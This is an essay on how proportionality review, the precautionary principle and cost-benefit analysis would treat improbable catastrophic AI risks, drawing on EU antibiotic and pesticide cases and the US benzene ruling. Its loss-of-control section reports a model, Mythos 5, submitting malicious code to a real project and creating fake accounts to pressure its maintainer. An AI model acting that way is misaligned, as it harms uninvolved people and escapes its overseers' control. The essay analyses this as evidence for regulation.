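# Proportionality, precaution and cost-benefit analysis applied to unlikely but catastrophic AI outcomes

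## The three legal tests and the evidence on AI catastrophe

Courts and officials have three main tests for whether a government's restriction on a dangerous product or activity is justified. In proportionality review, a court asks whether a measure pursues a legitimate aim, can help achieve it, restricts people no more than necessary, and imposes a burden that the aim's importance justifies. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm does not by itself justify delaying protective measures. In cost-benefit analysis, officials express a measure's expected costs and benefits in money as far as possible and compare the totals. European law relies mainly on proportionality and precaution, while American regulators rely mainly on cost-benefit analysis.

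These tests developed around ordinary hazards such as pesticides, food additives and factory dust. They fit poorly with catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, comparable economic destruction or human extinction. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often such an event happens, and if humans went extinct, nobody could correct the rule that had failed to prevent it.

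### Proportionality review

Judges brought proportionality into European Union law. According to an encyclopedia entry, Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, the Court of Justice first acknowledged it in a 1956 case, and its model seems to have been German administrative law. The principle now has two written bases. Article 5(4) of the EU Treaty, in *Title I Common Provisions*, applies to the Union's own action, whose content and form "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to limits on rights such as property, free expression and the freedom to run a business. Any such limit must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, be necessary, and genuinely serve the general interest or the rights of others.

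Take an imaginary law under which nobody may train a very large AI model without a licence. A court working through the full test would ask:

1. Does the law pursue a legitimate aim? Public safety is one, and governments rarely lose here.
2. Is the law suited to that aim? Licensing has to make the danger smaller, at least to some degree.
3. Is it necessary, or would something milder, such as compulsory testing, protect people equally well?
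4. Is the burden on developers and users in proportion to the protection gained?

The necessity test limits governments less than it appears to. A strict rule fails the test only if a milder one would protect people equally well, and when the danger is human extinction, a government can argue that nearly any milder rule leaves slightly more risk. The outcome then depends mostly on the final step, weighing the rule's burden against the protection it provides, where judges have the least guidance.

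Lawmakers should apply the proportionality test while drafting a measure, and courts apply it later if a company, a citizen or a member state challenges the measure. In a review of EU powers, the UK government interpreted proportionality as requiring lawmakers to examine the need for action and its expected costs and benefits. In principle, the authority must justify its restrictions. But where EU institutions have wide discretion, the Court intervenes only if they make a manifest error, misuse their powers or manifestly exceed the limits of their discretion, which puts much of the burden back on the challenger.

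### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. The standard weak version is principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not oblige anyone to act, and the words "cost-effective" still allow economic considerations.

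The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, contains a much stronger version of the precautionary principle. People who propose a risky activity must show that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage to nature, and where they do not fully understand the possible harm, the activity should not proceed. A similar rule for AI would stop developers from training a new model until they could show it to be safe, which no developer can currently do rigorously.

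EU practice lies between the two. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified possible harmful effects, evaluated the available scientific data and established how uncertain the science is. Their measures must be proportional, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures and based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and they must review them as the science develops. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. The Commission also wanted officials to take account of the views of a minority of scientists, provided that the minority's credibility and reputation are recognised, which is an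 important condition in a field as divided as AI.

Political authorities decide whether to invoke precaution, and they do so before anyone has proved the harm. The European Commission says that judging an acceptable level of risk is a political responsibility. In most cases consumers have to show that a product is dangerous, but makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must demonstrate safety before selling them. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may shift the burden of proof to the producer for other products as well, case by case. EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, found no universally accepted definition of the principle and reported that most experts do not think it calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

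### Cost-benefit analysis

An American official who carries out a cost-benefit analysis starts with a baseline, a forecast of what happens without the new rule. The official then lists the alternatives, predicts how each would change the baseline, puts a price on the changes, discounts those far in the future, and compares the totals. Finally, the official varies the most uncertain assumptions to see whether the result changes.

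The government also puts a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million in the United States. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A rule that costs $500 million a year and prevents 60 expected deaths a year therefore passes, because those prevented deaths are valued at $600 million. If it prevented only 40, it would fail unless it had enough other benefits.

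Since 1981, presidents have ordered most federal agencies to conduct a cost-benefit analysis before issuing a major rule, and a White House office reviews the result. The agency must explain why the benefits justify the costs, and a company that dislikes the rule can then challenge that explanation in court. The orders do not bind Congress or the states, so a legislature can pass an AI statute without doing this analysis.

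The tests overlap more than their reputations suggest, since the European ones also involve examining costs and benefits. But they differ in how the level of protection is set. European politicians choose a level, and the legal question is whether the measure fits it. The Commission adds, citing EU case law, that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. In cost-benefit analysis, the level is determined by the calculation.

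### Cautious Europe, calculating America

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested quantitatively whether Europe is the more cautious of the two. They criticized earlier comparisons for drawing broad conclusions from single sectors or from a few prominent cases, such as genetically modified food, that were not chosen at random.

The researchers collected 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, mostly academic work on how people perceive danger. They dropped entries that concerned other parts of the world or were too vague to study, such as "lifestyle", and merged duplicates, which left 2,878 distinct risks. They drew 100 of these at random. Two of the researchers independently scored each risk for every year from 1970 through 2004: +1 if the European rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were, and 0 if the two were equal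 or the researchers could not tell. They resolved disagreements by discussion and weighted each score by how confident they were in it. Because they scored each year, a region that regulated early gained a point for every year its rules remained stricter.

On a scale from −1 (United States stricter) to +1 (Europe stricter), the average over all risks and years was 0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Neither figure differs statistically significantly from zero. In the categories where the difference did seem significant, including alcohol, tobacco and drugs, the United States was stricter. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average moved towards Europe by 0.06, about the same as if three risks in a hundred had switched from stricter regulation in the United States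 to stricter regulation in Europe.

An essay in The Regulatory Review makes the bolder claim that there was a significant shift around 1990, with American standards more often the stricter ones before it and EU standards since. Hammitt and colleagues found weak support for the direction of that shift and very little for its size. Fabry and Garbasso (2014) also reject the picture of a generally cautious Europe in *The Reality of Precaution*, their summary of a later book of the same name that Wiener and Hammitt helped to edit. They write that each side applies precaution occasionally, and to different risks.

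This evidence settles less about AI than one would like. Hammitt and colleagues recorded a tie wherever information was missing, which pulls the average towards zero, and they compared rules as enacted, regardless of enforcement. They also weighted every risk equally, and they admit that their method would miss a region that was strict about large dangers and lax about small ones. That pattern is the one most relevant to catastrophic risk. Only one of the 100 sampled risks fell into their "global" category. Europe was stricter on it in all 35 years, but one risk is too few to support a theory.

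Another limitation is that the study measures strictness, while "calculating America" is a claim about method. Two governments can set the same limit for a chemical, one through precaution and the other through cost-benefit analysis. The study's figures are strong evidence against the view that Europe is stricter across the board, but European and American institutions could still respond differently to a danger that one method handles and the other does not.

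### Equal expected deaths, unequal treatment

The usual measure of an extreme but improbable harm is its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, for example, means the same expected deaths as a certainty of killing 800,000, because 8 billion divided by 10,000 is 800,000.

Few people regard certain deaths and a 1-in-10,000 risk of human extinction as equivalent, but they disagree about which is worse. Some find the certain deaths more pressing because those people will die, whereas extinction almost certainly won't happen. Others would do far more to avoid the risk of extinction because it would also prevent all later generations from existing, a loss that a count of deaths leaves out.

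The legal tests also give different results for the two dangers. An analyst who compares only expected values is indifferent between the certain deaths and the 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction: at $10 million a life, each has an expected cost of $8 trillion, and removing either is worth up to that sum. (The $10 million figure comes from small risks to individuals, and it is far from clear that it applies to a whole species.) For a court doing proportionality review, the certain deaths are an easy case, since the government can prove the harm and later count whether the measure reduced it. With the 1-in-10,000 danger, the developer's lawyers will ask for evidence that a licensing law cuts the chance to 1 in 20,000 rather than leaving it unchanged, and the government has no record of past extinctions to cite. An official applying precaution must first ask whether any scientific evaluation has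 identified the danger. If one has, the weak version of precaution permits the official to act, and a strong version may require stopping the activity however small the chance.

The example is also simpler than the real problem because it supplies the probability. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, people can name the outcomes but cannot give defensible probabilities for them. Suppose experts put the probability that everyone dies at anywhere from one in a million to one in ten. Expected deaths would range from 8,000 to 800 million, and an analyst could support nearly any policy by choosing a number from that range. Published estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI also differ by orders of magnitude.

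Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without considering probabilities. If the worst result of building an AI system is that everyone dies, and the worst result of not building it is that people miss out on new medicines and a good deal of wealth, maximin favours not building it, whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a billion. Strong versions of the precautionary principle come close to this rule, and philosophers and lawyers dispute whether it is a sensible way to run a society.

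### Cyberattacks: measured capability

The uncertainty is deeper for some AI dangers than for others. For cyberattacks, evaluators have directly measured what the models can do. The most striking measurements are in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing whether a model can break in. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted way in. The institute spent five months on it, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

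OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. As recently as April 2026, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in a different set of problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

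OpenAI labels its threshold for this sort of ability "Critical". A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The AI Security Institute says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

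The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions would behave differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two more limitations: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The larger gap is between breaking into a network and causing a catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen, someone would have to aim such a model at power, water or hospitals, the defenders would have to fail, and the damage would have to happen faster than it could be repaired. The tests don't provide a probability for any of those steps. Still, a regulator who had to persuade a court that the danger is more than speculation could cite the results as solid evidence.

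### Biological weapons: partial measurement

It would be illegal to test fully whether AI helps people make a biological weapon, so evaluators use indirect tests. They compare a model's answers to virology questions with experts' answers, or they have beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with and without AI.

Laboratory tests are more informative than question-and-answer tests, and their results have been less alarming. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial, published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable. Trained biologists are also a concern,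 and the trial did not test what they could do with a 2026 model. Evaluators can therefore measure a model's knowledge and some of the practical help it gives, but they must rely on expert judgment to estimate whether that would enable someone to make a weapon that kills millions.

### Loss of control: inference from smaller failures

Catastrophic loss of control means that people could no longer correct AI systems or shut them down. It has not happened, so the evidence consists of smaller failures from which one might extrapolate. In one serious failure, during the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations in July 2026, models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project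 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

The model may have mistaken real people for part of the simulation, but this only partly explains its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by recreating the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described its targets as simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

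Some evidence is reassuring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

Extrapolating from the July incident to a catastrophe requires assuming that models keep gaining ability, that stronger models still overstep, and that human monitoring fails at a critical moment. The first assumption has the best support, at least for cyberattacks. The evidence for the other two is thin, and no one has a defensible probability for all three together. An official working from the Commission's guidelines could fairly record that models have acted against real people outside their instructions and that the science is uncertain, but would have almost nothing to record about the likelihood of catastrophe.

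## The European antibiotic ban: how much evidence precaution requires

The leading European case on precaution concerns antibiotics in animal feed. For years farmers had mixed very low doses into the feed of healthy animals, which then grew faster and needed less food to reach slaughter weight. On 17 December 1998 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, banned four of these antibiotics. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer Animal Health produced. Pfizer sued to have the ban annulled, but the Court of First Instance ruled against it in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), usually cited in English as *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*.

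Low doses of an antibiotic kill the susceptible bacteria in an animal's gut and leave the resistant ones to multiply. The resistant bacteria, or their genes, may then reach people, mainly through food. Virginiamycin belongs to a family of drugs called streptogramins, and bacteria that resist one of them often resist the others. Doctors were counting on a new streptogramin, Synercid, to treat hospital infections that had stopped responding to older drugs. The fear was that farm use of virginiamycin would breed resistance to Synercid, and that patients could then die of infections the drug would otherwise have cured. In 1998 nobody had proved that farm use was causing such resistance in people.

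### The committee that disagreed

Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, and the Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition to assess the Danish evidence. The case note *Precautionary Principle* quotes the committee's conclusion of July 1998 that using virginiamycin posed no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark". The committee sympathised with the Danish concern but thought the data did not justify a ban, and the Council banned the product despite that conclusion.

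Pfizer argued that the Council had put political expediency ahead of science. The judges replied that scientists advise and the public authority decides, because only the authority has political responsibility. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority may depart from its committee's advice only to protect health, and only after carefully and impartially examining all the relevant aspects of the case, including the committee's reasoning.

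The Council could meet these conditions because other experts had reached a different view. A 1997 World Health Organization report found enough evidence for concern despite the uncertainty. Thirteen experts at the Health Council of the Netherlands admitted that they did not know how much farm use contributed to resistance in people, but still called for an end to antibiotic growth promoters. A British House of Lords committee, which had heard from many scientists, including a Pfizer employee, recommended withdrawing drugs such as virginiamycin, by law if the industry would not do it voluntarily.

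The Court of First Instance refused to decide which scientists were right. It found great uncertainty on the central question and held that contrary evidence did not show that the Council had exceeded its discretion. Pfizer had argued only that the link was very unlikely, not impossible. The ruling therefore gives some support to anyone who wants to regulate an improbable danger. But the Council never accepted that the probability was tiny, so the case doesn't show how judges would treat a probability that everyone agreed was small, only how they treat a disputed one.

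### Data short of proof

On the same day, the same judges of the Court of First Instance rejected a challenge from Alpharma, the largest European supplier of bacitracin zinc, another of the four banned antibiotics. *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) states the same rule on evidence as Pfizer's case. An authority may act once the available data adequately support the existence of a risk, even if nobody has conclusively shown that the risk is real or how serious the harm would be, but it may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified".

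Authorities cannot insist on zero risk, since nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm. They must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, but they may act without a full one if the data are too poor. Once the minimum of evidence exists, politicians decide how probable and severe a harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable. They may consider how far the harm would spread, how long it would last, whether it would be reversible and whether it might be delayed.

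For catastrophes, this means that politicians may tolerate only a much smaller probability of an irreversible disaster than of a recoverable accident, but the severity of an outcome does not make up for having no data. The judges never said how probable a harm must be before it stops being conjecture, and they did not require the authority to estimate the probability numerically.

There was less evidence against bacitracin zinc than against virginiamycin. Few researchers had studied it, doctors rarely prescribed it, and the Council had not asked the scientific committee for an opinion on it. The Council relied on experiments showing how resistance to related antibiotics could pass from animals to people, and reasoned that the mechanism was probably similar for bacitracin zinc. Alpharma's experts objected that each antibiotic is different and that only experiments on bacitracin zinc could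 support reliable conclusions. But when the judges questioned one of them, Professor Ø. Olsvik, he conceded that a public authority could acceptably rely on the experiments with the other drugs.

The Court of First Instance accepted the Council's policy of banning any antibiotic used both as a growth promoter and as a human medicine. The court noted that the Council had left four other growth promoters on the market, which was evidence that the Council was not pursuing zero risk.

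### What proportionality added

After showing a risk, the Council still had to defend the ban as proportionate. Pfizer mainly argued that the ban had the wrong target, because resistance in people comes chiefly from doctors overprescribing antibiotics. The judges answered that better prescribing would complement the ban, not replace it. The ban could therefore be suited to its aim even if it was not enough to achieve that aim alone.

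Industry groups supporting Pfizer argued that the ban on growth promoters would backfire because more animals would fall ill and farmers would treat them with more antibiotics. Sweden provided evidence on this, having banned antibiotics as feed additives in 1986. Swedish farms had serious animal health problems for about three years, then overcame them with better hygiene, and total antibiotic use in farming fell. The industry groups pointed out that Sweden, with at most 1.5 percent of the Community's production, farmed less intensively than Denmark or the Netherlands. The judges agreed that the ban on growth promoters would probably hurt more in those countries, but did not think this made it manifestly inappropriate.

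Alpharma proposed a gradual phase-out as a milder measure. It lost on this point because experts regarded resistance as virtually irreversible, so a later ban would not remove resistant bacteria that had spread during the phase-out. The same argument can be made against almost any proposal to wait and see about an irreversible harm. It is persuasive when there is evidence that the harm is irreversible, as there was here.

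Several facts helped the Council on the final question, whether the burden was excessive. Farmers could raise animals without these drugs, although at a higher cost. The ban was provisional, the institutions had a duty to re-examine it, and in most countries sellers had six months to clear their stocks. Alpharma's large investments did not change the result, since protecting health may justify even substantial losses for some businesses.

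Proportionality therefore limited precaution less than the four-part test suggests. In agricultural policy, the judges would annul a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate, and they found that this ban was not. But a permanent ban on a product that people could not easily replace would have been harsher, and would have lacked most of the features that the judges cited in the Council's favour.

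### Cost-benefit analysis inside a European ruling

Both companies also complained about the cost-benefit analysis. The Council accepted that the institutions had to do one and said that they had made no errors in it. In paragraph 323 of the Alpharma judgment, the judges described cost-benefit analysis as "a particular expression of the principle of proportionality" in cases of risk management. They said the same in paragraph 410 of the Pfizer judgment.

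That makes it hard to draw a sharp contrast between a Europe that weighs principles and an America that weighs costs, although an American official would barely have recognised the cost-benefit analysis that the judges accepted. Alpharma said that, as far as it knew, nobody had carried one out. The Court of First Instance found it in reports that other bodies had written, including the Dutch report on the likely effects of a ban and a Swedish report on the economic effects of Sweden's own. By the estimates before the court, Swedish pig farmers had lost 74 million kronor in earnings and poultry farmers 12 million, but the judges cited no monetary value for keeping an antibiotic effective. They began from the rule that public health takes precedence over economic considerations, and asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error.

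So the European institutions had to consider both costs and benefits, but they did not have to measure them in the same unit. This approach avoids putting a price on a catastrophe, which may be impossible to do well. However, it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the institutions gave the benefits too much or too little weight.

### The Commission's guidelines and the pesticide cases

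The European Commission published its guidelines on precaution in February 2000, after the ban and before the judgments, and the judges largely endorsed them. The Commission required proportionality and an examination of costs and benefits, and wrote that a measure should last as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. It presented these conditions partly as a guard against governments using precaution as an excuse for protectionism.

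According to the General Court's judgment in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), an annex to the guidelines says that a cautious assessor may adopt the worst-case hypothesis where data are inadequate. The Commission acknowledged that combining such hypotheses exaggerates the real risk, but considered that this gives some assurance against underestimating it. The passage is about filling gaps in an assessment that has already identified a hazard, so it does not allow an assessor to start from a worst case that no data support.

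The Bayer case arose from restrictions on three neonicotinoid insecticides that the Commission imposed in 2013 to protect bees. Two studies published the year before had suggested that ordinary exposure could seriously harm colonies. The European Food Safety Authority thought the bees in those studies had probably consumed more insecticide per hour than bees usually do in the field, and called for more research. Its full review then found high acute risks from several crops and routes of exposure, and many gaps in the data.

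The General Court, formerly called the Court of First Instance, ruled against the manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta. It repeated that a purely hypothetical risk cannot justify precautionary measures. It also held that producers bear the burden of proof when they seek approval, but the Commission bears it when it wants to withdraw an approval early. To meet that burden, the Commission needs only "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about whether the substance still qualifies. Bayer appealed, and the European Court of Justice (2021) upheld the restrictions. PAN Europe, a campaign group that had intervened against Bayer, welcomed the judgment as support for acting under uncertainty.

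In 2018, on the same day it ruled against Bayer, the General Court annulled restrictions on BASF's insecticide fipronil because the Commission had imposed them without first analysing their impact (*Communiqué de presse n° 68/18*, 2018). The duty to examine costs and benefits therefore has some force, since judges will accept a rough analysis but still require that one be done.

In all these cases companies complained of too much precaution. The opposite complaint reached the European Court of Justice (2019) through the criminal trial of Mathieu Blaise and 20 other activists, who had damaged containers of weedkiller in French shops. They argued that the EU's pesticide regulation was invalid because it protected people too little. The court accepted that the precautionary principle binds lawmakers too, but found nothing that made the regulation invalid. The article *Judicial Review of Compliance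 with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* concludes that judicial review can hardly do justice to the principle. PAN Europe's *Letter to EFSA* (2026) notes that both EU courts have since reaffirmed that approval under the regulation depends on showing at least one representative use to be safe under realistic conditions.

The wide discretion that protected the antibiotic ban also protects lawmakers who do little, so these rulings give little reason to expect judges to force a reluctant EU to act against a catastrophic risk.

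### Alexy's weight formula

The judgments leave the final weighing vague. The best-known attempt to make it precise comes from Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, who set out his weight formula in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003). EU courts do not calculate with it, but it shows what a structured weighing would have to contain. For a measure that protects one principle and interferes with another, the formula is:

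weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the principle that the measure protects, such as life, and the bottom line the one it restricts, such as the freedom to run a business. *I* is the seriousness of the harm to that principle. In the top line, this is the harm expected without the measure, and in the bottom line, the harm the measure would cause. It is 1 if the harm is light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. *W* is the principle's abstract importance, on the same scale. *R* is the reliability of the factual claims, which is 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if merely not evidently false. A result above 1 favours the measure, and a result below 1 counts against it. If the result is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

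Suppose a government restricts AI development to prevent a catastrophe for which the evidence is weak. The harm is serious (4), life has the highest abstract weight (4), and the claim is merely not evidently false (1/4), so the numerator is 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4. The restriction is moderate (2), economic freedom has a middling abstract weight (2), and the burden is certain (1), so the denominator is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The ratio is 1, so the legislature may go ahead. If life and economic freedom had equal abstract weight, the ratio would be 1/2 and the restriction would fail.

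With the same abstract weights, the result varies with the evidence and the severity of the restriction:

| Evidence for the catastrophe | Light restriction | Moderate restriction | Serious restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Plausible | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Certain | 8 | 4 | 2 |

It makes sense that weak evidence can justify a reporting duty but not a ban, and that better evidence justifies more. But a thousand deaths are surely a serious harm, so they score 4, and human extinction also scores 4 because that is the top of the scale. Alexy's formula therefore gives the same weight to a given probability of killing a thousand people as to the same probability of killing 8 billion, which is 8 million times as bad in expected-value terms.

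The reliability factor has a similar defect. It grades how well the evidence supports a claim, not how probable the harm is. Scientists might be very confident that an activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people, but the formula has no separate term for that probability. If a court used *R* for probability instead, its lowest value would be 1/4, so one in a million would count the same as one in ten thousand.

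Alexy replies that the scale can be finer. Dividing each of the three grades into three more gives nine steps, from 1 to 256 if each is double the last. This helps but falls far short, because representing a ratio of 8 million takes about 23 doublings. Alexy also doubts that people can make sense of very fine distinctions here, and treats the numbers as a way of displaying judgements that need supporting arguments. On this view, a court that gives extinction and a thousand deaths the same score errs mainly by omitting the most important argument, rather than by misusing the formula.

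Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, defends a form of proportionality that has no fixed scale. A court following his approach compares the additional benefit of a measure with the additional harm to the right, taking account of how probable each is. This comparison does not cap harms at "serious". But judges would have no rule for how much more weight to give extinction than a thousand deaths, so they would again have to rely on intuition.

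There is a better defence, which I think is obvious given the antibiotic rulings. It is appropriate because judges don't do the weighing from scratch.

Politicians set the acceptable level of risk, and under the rule in *Pfizer* they may consider the extent and reversibility of the harm. They can therefore treat extinction as far worse than a thousand deaths, even if the scale a court uses does not distinguish between them. But this defence works only when governments choose to act, because a court using such a scale has no basis for faulting a legislature that treats extinction as just another serious harm.

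### Which AI risks would pass

An authority defending an AI restriction under these rulings would have to support the risk with scientific data but would not have to prove it. It could easily meet that standard for cyberattacks. Government evaluators have watched models break into a hardened simulated network without human help, which is better evidence of a hazard than the Council had for bacitracin zinc. Nobody has shown that such an attack would cause mass deaths, but the Council banned the antibiotics even though resistance had not been traced all the way from farm to patient.

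The evidence on biological weapons would probably pass too, though the authority would have to do more work. A developer would cite the randomised trial in which novices did no better at laboratory tasks with AI. The authority could depart from that trial's findings, as it could from the scientific committee's opinion in Pfizer's case, but it would have to engage with the reasoning behind them. It could point to the trial's limits, such as its use of older models, but would need experts willing to say that those limits matter.

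Loss of control is the hardest case to judge, and the closest precedent is bacitracin zinc. The Council drew conclusions about this little-studied drug from better-studied relatives because scientists had reason to think the drugs shared a mechanism. An AI regulator could similarly draw conclusions about future, more capable models from existing ones that have already acted against real people outside their instructions. This should be enough to establish a risk that AI systems will exceed their instructions and do damage. There is much less evidence for the further claim that people could permanently lose the ability to stop them. Nobody has observed an AI system that people could not shut down, whereas in 1998 scientists had observed resistant bacteria in both animals and people and were arguing about the connection.

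A regulator could narrow that gap by commissioning a formal scientific assessment before acting, as the judges require, and asking the assessors to distinguish the steps towards loss of control that researchers have observed from those they infer. Disagreement among the experts would not prevent the regulator from acting. A scenario supported only by a philosophical argument about what a future superintelligence would want, without experiments on existing systems, would most likely count as conjecture, even if the argument were correct.

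## American courts on benzene and worst-case analysis

The EU courts never said how probable a harm must be before a government may act against it. The US Supreme Court came closer to an answer in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high doses. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Industry groups sued, and the Court struck down the new limit.

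### Why OSHA lost

OSHA had ample evidence that benzene was dangerous well above 10 ppm, but very little about its effects at or below that level. The best study came from Dow Chemical, which found three leukemia deaths in a group of 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been normal. The three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because the three had probably also worked with other carcinogens, and no workers with much heavier exposure had died of leukemia.

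OSHA relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens. It assumed that every dose carries some risk unless industry proves otherwise, and it set the limit as low as companies could technically and financially manage. When it proposed the limit, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was achievable, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. OSHA estimated that companies would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that to reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers.

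Justice Stevens wrote the plurality opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), meaning that no majority of the justices agreed on all of its reasoning. The statute allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and Stevens argued that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find, before setting a limit, that existing exposures posed a "significant risk" and that a change in practice would reduce it. It also had to show, with substantial evidence, that the significant risk more likely than not existed.

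Under that burden, OSHA could regulate a 1-in-1,000 risk without showing that anyone would probably die. The evidence only had to make it more likely than not that the risk was about that large.

Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer is clearly not significant, but if regularly inhaling gasoline vapor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call that risk significant. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to draw its line between them. He did not require an exact probability, and he allowed cautious assumptions about carcinogens where "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. Only three of the nine justices signed this part of the opinion, but OSHA later treated a risk of one in a thousand over a working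 life as clearly significant.

An industry witness had estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to 15 deaths, or a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each worker. This is far closer to Stevens's example of a significant risk than to his trivial one. OSHA might have won with the industry's estimate, but it refused to rely on any number. In 1987 it issued the 1 ppm limit again with a quantitative risk assessment. The ruling therefore delayed protection for workers by about nine years. That delay was a serious loss, but a society can survive it, which would not be true of every delay in regulating a catastrophic risk.

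Stevens also worried that OSHA would have "unprecedented power over American industry" if any possible risk justified the strictest feasible limit, because industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens. He suggested that a statute giving an agency so much discretion might be unconstitutional. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought this statute was unconstitutional.

The plurality did not decide whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. A year later, in a case on cotton dust, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA did not have to. So one of the main American safety statutes doesn't rest on cost-benefit analysis. It requires OSHA to find a significant risk and then reduce it as far as is feasible.

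### What the odds leave out

Both of Stevens's examples are about the chance that one person dies. Suppose 30,000 workers each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, so 30 of them can be expected to die. Now suppose some event has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Each person's risk is a thousand times lower than the workers', but the expected deaths are 8,000. An agency that looked only at individual odds might regulate the factory and ignore the larger danger.

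Individual odds also don't show whether people would die separately or together. If 8 billion people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk, about 8,000 of them will almost certainly die. If the same risk comes from a single event that would kill them all, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Benzene gives one worker leukemia without affecting the next, so the justices had no reason to consider the difference.

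The opinion does not stop an agency from counting severity as part of significance, and other courts had already done so. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case on lead in gasoline, a federal appeals court reasoned that a small risk of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a larger risk of a smaller one. But that court was interpreting a different statute. If an agency simply multiplies probability by severity, it soon gains the unlimited power that worried Stevens. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction comes to eight expected deaths, so an agency could justify regulating nearly anything by describing a large enough disaster. Agencies need a minimum standard of evidence to exclude invented disasters, and American environmental officials spent years arguing about what it should be.

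### Supertankers in Galveston Bay

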